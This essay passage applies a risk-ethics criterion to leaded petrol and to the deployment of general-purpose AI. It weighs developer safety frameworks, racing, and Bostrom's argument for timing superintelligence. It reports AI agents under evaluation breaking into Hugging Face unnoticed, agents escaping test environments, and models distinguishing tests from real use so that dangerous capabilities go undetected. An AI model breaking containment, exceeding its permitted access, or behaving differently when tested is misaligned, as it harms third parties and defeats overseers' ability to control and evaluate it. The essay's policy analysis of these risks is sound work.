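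At a government conference that year, Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the lead industry, promised that sales would stop at once if anyone could show an actual danger. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) explains why this apparently reasonable offer protected the industry for decades. Lead's critics had to prove harm, but the industry paid for most of the research and could always point to remaining uncertainty. Another doctor at the conference proposed the opposite rule, that companies should keep leaded petrol off the market until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous.

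Experts appointed after the conference found no good reason to ban the fuel, but they warned that much wider use might create dangers they had not been able to study. They wanted the investigation to continue, but the Public Health Service refused to pay for it and left further research to the industry. The United States and Europe began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the British government accepted in 1983 that lead should be removed from petrol, but filling stations sold leaded petrol until 2000.

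Kehoe's rule conflicts with Steigleder's principle that the agent bears the burden of argument. But requiring conclusive proof of safety can be too strict, because nobody can provide it for a technology whose future uses are unknown. Steigleder's requirement that someone at least make the usefulness of financial products plausible is a better starting point. It seems sensible to demand stronger evidence as a technology spreads, as it becomes harder to withdraw, and as its possible harm becomes graver.

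Small trials can provide some of this evidence. Suppose 10,000 people use a new device for a year and none of them dies from it. The true risk could still be 2 in 10,000, since the chance of seeing no deaths would then be

(1 − 0.0002)^10,000 ≈ 14 percent.

If 100 million people used the device, that risk would kill 20,000 of them a year. A successful trial of this size is therefore a reason to allow a larger trial, perhaps with a million people, but not to sell the device to everyone. Trials also reveal little about cumulative and systemic risks. For example, a few hundred cars running on leaded petrol would hardly have changed a city's air. Regulators need to estimate what would happen if everyone used the technology, and check those estimates as its use grows.

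Anyone offering evidence that a technology averts greater risks should identify a danger, a use of the technology that would reduce it, and the people who would be safer. A general promise of progress is not enough. For example, an executive of the company that sold the lead additive called it a "gift of God", but that did not show that it protected anyone from a greater danger. Unknown future benefits can be a reason for experiments that are safe and easy to stop, but they cannot justify known R-risks, partly because the future may also bring unknown harms.

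No single company can supply all the evidence needed to judge a general-purpose technology. Its makers know most about the properties common to all its uses, so they should have to show that the way they release it controls the risks arising from those properties. A company that puts it to a particular use should have to show that this use averts a greater danger than it creates and that no safer method would do as well. Neither can be expected to know the total effect of thousands of uses by other companies, so a public authority has to study cumulative and systemic risks. The makers can pay for this research through a levy, but they should not choose the researchers or approve the results.

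The authority should also limit how long each permission lasts. If a licence expires after five years, the maker has to present new evidence to keep selling, without critics having to prove enough harm to stop the sales. This works only if people can still manage without the technology when the licence expires. Hospitals that rely on a new system may therefore need to keep an older one working, even if this seems wasteful in most years.

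## Deploying general-purpose AI models

The same AI model can explain a blood test, write an advertisement and help a criminal break into a bank. Many of the people it endangers will never use it. This section applies Steigleder's criterion to such models, which no published work seems to have done. It concerns deployment, which means putting a model to use, whether the users are the public, a few selected customers or the developer's own staff.

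### Risks to people who never agreed to them

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. People may use a model maliciously, to commit fraud, carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A model may malfunction, by giving unreliable answers or, in the worst case, by escaping human control. Systemic risks arise from widespread use and include disruption of the labour market and loss of human autonomy.

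Users accept some of these risks. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice can easily find out that the answer may be wrong. But a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam did not accept that risk, and neither did someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image or who could be infected by an engineered virus. A customer cannot consent for them by agreeing to a company's terms of service.

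Not all of these dangers are R-risks, which must be both serious and insufficiently controlled. Two events in 2026 help show whether the dangers from AI models meet each condition.

In July 2026, AI agents that the developer OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the hack lasted several days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the hack while it was happening. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

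The break-in is good evidence of insufficient control but not of serious harm. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, points out that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He nevertheless worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). This forecast comes from a competitor, though he reports similar, less severe incidents at his own company.

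OpenAI's agents endangered Hugging Face during a test, not through a product OpenAI had sold. Keeping a model off the market therefore does not remove all its risks, so a developer needs to justify training and testing a dangerous model as well as releasing it.

The second event did harm outsiders. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen these attacks increase markedly since September. Attackers combine automated hacking software with cheap models that anyone can download, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that the attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

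If a hospital leaves a known flaw unrepaired and attackers use it to shut down its computers, the patients suffer, and they can't be blamed because they had no say in the hospital's security. A developer also has to expect that many organisations will be slow to repair their systems, just as a carmaker has to expect that some drivers will be tired.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts judged users of AI and the general public to be the most vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

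In many fields, the people most responsible for a risk are not those most vulnerable to it. People who cross a bridge, for example, are more vulnerable to its collapse than the engineers who designed it. But as Saeri and colleagues observe, this gives those who could reduce the risk too little reason to do so. This supports Steigleder's rule that the agent, here the developer, bears the burden of argument. A developer that profits from a release and bears few of its dangers should not also get the benefit of the doubt.

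The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no further measures. They put the chance at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, such as skill in deception or weapons design. Even with practical countermeasures, they put all 24 risks above 5 percent and five of them, including weapons and cyberattacks, above 10 percent.

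It would be a mistake to put these numbers straight into the greater-risk condition. "Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in losses. At $5 million per life, the illustrative value used earlier for industrial dust, $100 billion is equivalent to 20,000 deaths, a fiftieth of a million. Nor can anyone simply combine the 24 figures. If the risks were independent and each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

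1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71 percent,

but the categories overlap, so one attack with an AI-designed virus could count under two of them. Saeri and colleagues themselves describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies. They are still strong evidence that informed people regard the risks as serious, and the study leaves open what deployment might avert. Developers and their supporters offer three main answers.

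### Helping defenders to find and repair flaws

Software contains many undiscovered flaws, and a model that can find them can help the software's owners repair them before criminals break in. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, names defence against cyber threats among the benefits that AI already brings. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month.

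The number of repairs doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented. When Horne gave his figures, he warned that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale, and three weeks later his agency reported the rise in attacks. A hospital has to close every flaw, after checking that the repair will not switch off a ventilator, while an attacker needs only one open flaw and loses little if an attempt fails. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* makes the general point that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, although it says there is still much they can do. One of the agency's technical chiefs expects attackers to benefit more than defenders, at least in the short term.

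Even if defenders gain more overall, the gains may go to the wrong people. Suppose attackers break into 5 percent of a country's 1,000 hospitals each year. A new model lets the 800 hospitals with good security staff reduce their risk to 1 percent, but the risk to the other 200 rises to 20 percent:

| Hospitals | Break-ins a year without the model | Break-ins a year with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 800 with good security staff | 40 | 8 |
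| 200 without | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 48 |

The model slightly reduces the total, but patients of the 200 hospitals are four times as likely to be affected as before. The release fails the each-person condition until someone protects those patients. If the developer or the government paid for good security in those hospitals too, there would be only ten break-ins a year and every patient would be safer. Small firms, schools and poor countries are in the same position as the 200 hospitals, and there are far more of them.

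A developer can obtain the defensive benefit more safely through restricted release, giving the model first to the people who maintain important software. Suppose maintainers need 60 days to repair a flaw and distribute the fix. If everyone receives the model on the same day, attackers have up to 60 days to exploit the flaws it finds. If maintainers receive it 90 days before everyone else, they can fix most of the flaws before attackers can use the model to look for them. While this option is available, the argument from defence justifies restricted release, not immediate general release.

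OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* gives a reason to be wary of restricting access to models. It holds that the future is safer if power is widely distributed, because more of the world can then help to build defences. A list of trusted users tends to include large companies and leave out the small organisations, such as clinics, that most need help. If a government or a few firms permanently kept the best models to themselves, they might also use them against everyone else. These are good objections to withholding models for long periods, but giving trusted users a three-month head start hardly concentrates power, and the developer can add small organisations' software suppliers to the list.

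Restriction also has practical limits. Attackers already buy access from illegal resellers, and any head start gained by withholding a model ends once an equally capable one is free to download. A narrower system would not help much in this field either, since finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding it to exploit it.

The baseline favours the developer in one important respect, because attackers already have cheap models and withholding new ones would not end AI-assisted attacks. Defenders without good models would be worse off than they are now. This is a strong reason to give defenders models, but a much weaker justification for a developer whose own earlier releases gave attackers their models.

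### A careful developer among careless ones

Anthropic builds models of the kind it warns about, and Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this makes the world safer. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so it will exist whatever one company does, but how dangerous it is depends on how its developers train, test and guard it. A developer that does this well can push its competitors to match it by publishing its methods and attracting the best staff, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

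Amodei also concedes the main difficulty, which is that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, but such a company makes the whole field move faster. Suppose the world faces a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if the careful company stays out, and that the company's example and research would lower this by 3 percentage points. If the faster race adds 2 points, the risk falls to 9 percent, and if it adds 4, the risk rises to 11. Nobody has measured either effect. Stories about recruits are evidence that competitors copy some practices, but they don't show how much sooner a dangerous model will arrive.

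Anthropic, like the careful water company that displaces a careless rival, could at most show that its own part in the race reduces the danger. Society could still avoid the race if it had a safer option, and the leading participants have recently begun to propose some.

Altman and Brockman want AI developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) may surpass people. Under their two principles, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and no developer should pass a limit without showing that it has sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

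The proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, Downes (2026) considers the proposal an elaborate way of having no limits at all. The suggested measure, perplexity, is also doubtful. It indicates how well a model predicts text, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly improve through techniques applied after initial training, so two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do.

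Downes's verdict seems too harsh, because a proposal without numbers can still be a first step towards an agreement. The proposal also weakens the argument from competition. A developer's claim that it must race because its rivals will not stop is harder to believe once those rivals have publicly asked for a common limit. The developer can still argue, as Amodei does, that competitors may need the government's help to coordinate lawfully, but then it should be pressing for that help. It can call the race inevitable only while a serious attempt to reach an agreement keeps failing.

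Developers have shown that they can also delay. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, it stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as people intend). Lost revenue is not a greater R-risk, so commercial cost alone cannot make such a delay unreasonable.

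Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days, a period that may grow, before using its most advanced models to improve later ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks this is absurdly little. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little does not help and the driver has to stop. If six more generations of models separate us from the critical point, as he optimistically supposes, the waits would add only 84 days in total.

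Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step, so it would be unfair to treat them as his whole plan. But he also believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the danger. At 14 days per model, a developer would need 26 models to gain a year. If a year of delay is possible and would do that much good, a release schedule that gains twelve weeks does not meet the necessity condition.

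Whether a long delay is possible depends mainly on China. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He wants it to resume only if negotiation fails, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

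Amodei and Lifland agree that losing the race would be bad, but disagree about what to do before anyone knows whether an agreement is possible. The necessity condition somewhat supports Lifland, because a society that claims to have no safer option must first have looked for one. But a pause for negotiations uses up part of the lead. If the United States is a year ahead and pauses for six months of talks that fail, it has only six months left for safety work. Governments could keep more of the lead by negotiating while development continues slowly, and Amodei also wants them to seek coordination with China.

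The size of the averted danger is uncertain too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model isn't enough for military domination, which also takes factories, energy and allies. If AI becomes powerful enough to make those irrelevant, it is unclear why the winner should expect to control it. A defender can reasonably answer that nobody should wait for proof of domination by a hostile power, but the same precaution applies to the loss of control that faster development makes more likely.

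This argument does better on the each-person condition than the argument from defence. A catastrophe would threaten people everywhere, so a developer that really lowered its probability would protect even people who never use a model. But this would not protect people from the ordinary harms of the developer's products, such as fraud or the loss of a livelihood, for which they would still need more immediate protection.

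### Added risk and total risk

The claim that others will act anyway has found its way into the rules by which companies judge their models. A company can ask how dangerous a model is in total, or only how much danger it adds to what people can already do. Companies revise their safety frameworks often, but several recent versions give the second question a large role:

- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracks dangers that are "net new", which people could not have brought about at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021.
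- Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and argue for regulation.

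The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code of July 2025 that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, focuses mainly on the risks a model itself creates. Companies that sign it commit to deciding whether the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable before they put it on the market. The code relaxes some duties for a model that is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, but it does not treat a risk as acceptable merely because a competitor's model creates the same one.

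There are good reasons to consider how much risk a model adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics of freely downloadable models should compare them with what people can already do using other tools, such as a search engine. If a model tells a would-be poisoner only what any library book would, withholding it protects nobody and deprives chemistry students of a useful way to learn. A test of total risk that ignored this comparison would forbid models that add no risk.

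The trouble begins when the comparison moves with each release. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious attacks a year, and a rule permits any model that raises the number by no more than 5 percent above its current level. Twenty models that each just pass would raise it to

100 × 1.05^20 ≈ 265 attacks a year.

If the rule always used the original 100 as its baseline, the second model would already fail. OpenAI avoids much of this problem by using older tools as the comparison. A test of whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack is more vulnerable to it, because the second company to release a dangerous model can say that the first company's customers could carry out the same attack.

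Steigleder's criterion gives added risk a more limited role. Added risk is the right measure of what a model imposes under the greater-risk condition, but a developer may not include in the baseline any misuse that its own earlier models wrongfully made possible. Adding only a small risk is also not enough to meet the criterion. A model that adds two expected deaths a year and prevents none fails it, even if other models cause a thousand.

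A company that lowers its safeguards because a rival has none also has to meet the necessity condition. Suppose a rival's unguarded model leads to 100 deaths a year, and a careful company would add only five more by removing its own safeguards, because most attackers already use the rival's model. The increase is proportionally small, but the company could prevent those five deaths by keeping its safeguards and losing some customers. The rival's wrongdoing does not reduce what the company owes to those five people, just as Ned's planned boat trip did not entitle anyone else to pollute the river.

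OpenAI's framework has a similar but stricter exception. The company may adjust its safeguards in response to a rival only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. In the example, it could meet these terms only by treating five deaths as too few to be meaningful, which would be hard to explain to the victims' families. The exception is easier to defend if the safeguard no longer protects anyone and blocks useful work, such as a hospital's search for flaws in its own network.

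Total risk matters most for society as a whole, because many small additions build up, as car exhaust does. A regulator therefore has to estimate the combined effect of all models and limit each one enough to keep the total down. At present, estimates of total risk and of the risk a single model adds are not very reliable. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed before release. A developer should not be able to report an added risk of zero just because a test found nothing.

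### Saving people who would otherwise die

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has a personal reason to feel that delay leads to deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the more usual comparison with Russian roulette. Without superintelligence, everyone alive today will die, mostly of disease or ageing, and superintelligence might prevent this.

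Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and uses deliberately simple numbers. Suppose the average person has 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and people died only at a young adult's rate, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it then increases a person's expected years of life if

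(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *p* below about 97 percent.

By Steigleder's criteria, this argument appeals to the right kind of benefit, because R-risks are measured against protection from death, including death from natural dangers. Waiting is not safe either, since about 60 million people die every year. Critics who describe rapid development as a gamble for profit overlook this.

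The 97 percent figure is nevertheless a poor guide to which risk is greater, because it depends on counting a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as one of 40. A theory of equal rights has no obvious reason to count lives this way, since it protects an 80-year-old's life as fully as a child's, although the child has many more years to lose. We could instead compare people's chances of dying within the next 20 years. If new medicine would cut that chance from 20 to 5 percent, a chance of extinction above roughly 16 percent would leave the average person less safe. This test is perhaps too strict, since people reasonably care about what happens after 20 years as well. People could disagree widely about where the limit should fall between 16 and 97 percent.

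Bostrom does not conclude that developers should simply hurry. In many versions of his model, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, while researchers make the system safer. How long a pause is worthwhile depends on how fast the danger falls. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would now have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise end death from disease, a year's wait improves the average person's chance of survival as long as it lowers that 10 percent by more than

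0.9 × 0.0075 ÷ 0.9925 ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, the argument from saving lives supports delay. It supports haste only when safety research has nearly stopped making progress.

The average also conceals a conflict between young and old. Suppose a year's wait would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent:

| Person | Chance of dying during the wait | Chance of survival if we go ahead now | Chance of survival if we wait |
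|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 0.1% | 90% | 90.9% |
| Average person | 0.75% | 90% | 90.3% |
| 90-year-old | 15% | 90% | 77% |

Going ahead now is much better for the 90-year-old and slightly worse for the 20-year-old. The young can object that a safer way of getting the same benefit exists for them, though they can't object that superintelligence is useless to them, since they too will grow old. The old can answer that the safer way will come too late for them. Because the criterion asks for a means that protects each person as effectively, it doesn't clearly favour either group, though the old have far more at stake in this example.

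The comparison with surgery fails on consent. A dying patient can accept a dangerous operation without endangering anyone else. If a developer in California builds a superintelligence that might kill everyone, it imposes that risk on a healthy teenager in Kenya who had no say. Defenders of building it may reply that everyone also has to bear the consequences of waiting. That is true, so consent cannot decide the question either way. But the developer would be creating the new danger, whereas it did not create old age, so the teenager has a claim against the developer that a 90-year-old dying of old age lacks.

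Narrower systems might avert many of the same deaths at much lower risk. AlphaFold, a system that Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, has been useful to biologists all over the world and cannot break into anyone's computer. General-purpose models can do more, for example by reading the literature, proposing experiments and correcting their own mistakes, so relying on narrow systems would probably cost time. Suppose it delayed treatments that save a million people a year by five years, at a cost of five million lives. That is a terrible loss. Yet in a world of eight billion people, it equals the expected loss from an additional

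5 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.06 percent

chance of human extinction, or about one in 1,600. Anyone who thinks general models add more than this to the danger should prefer the narrow ones, at least until safety research has reduced the difference.

These calculations concern the development of extremely capable systems, and they do little to justify most present deployments. A company that sells a chatbot for writing advertisements cannot justify doing so by citing a laboratory that uses the same model to look for antibiotics, just as the toy company could not cite the battery's use in hospitals.

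Even if the research succeeds, many people may not benefit. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. New medicines often reach poor patients many years after rich ones. A farmer in Malawi who faces the same risk of catastrophe as everyone else, but cannot afford the treatments meant to justify that risk, is less safe with the technology than without it. Developers who justify deployment by the promise of cures would have to help ensure that the farmer gets them, through licences for cheap production or a fund that buys treatments for poor countries. They would have to arrange this before deployment, while those who want to go ahead still need everyone else's cooperation.
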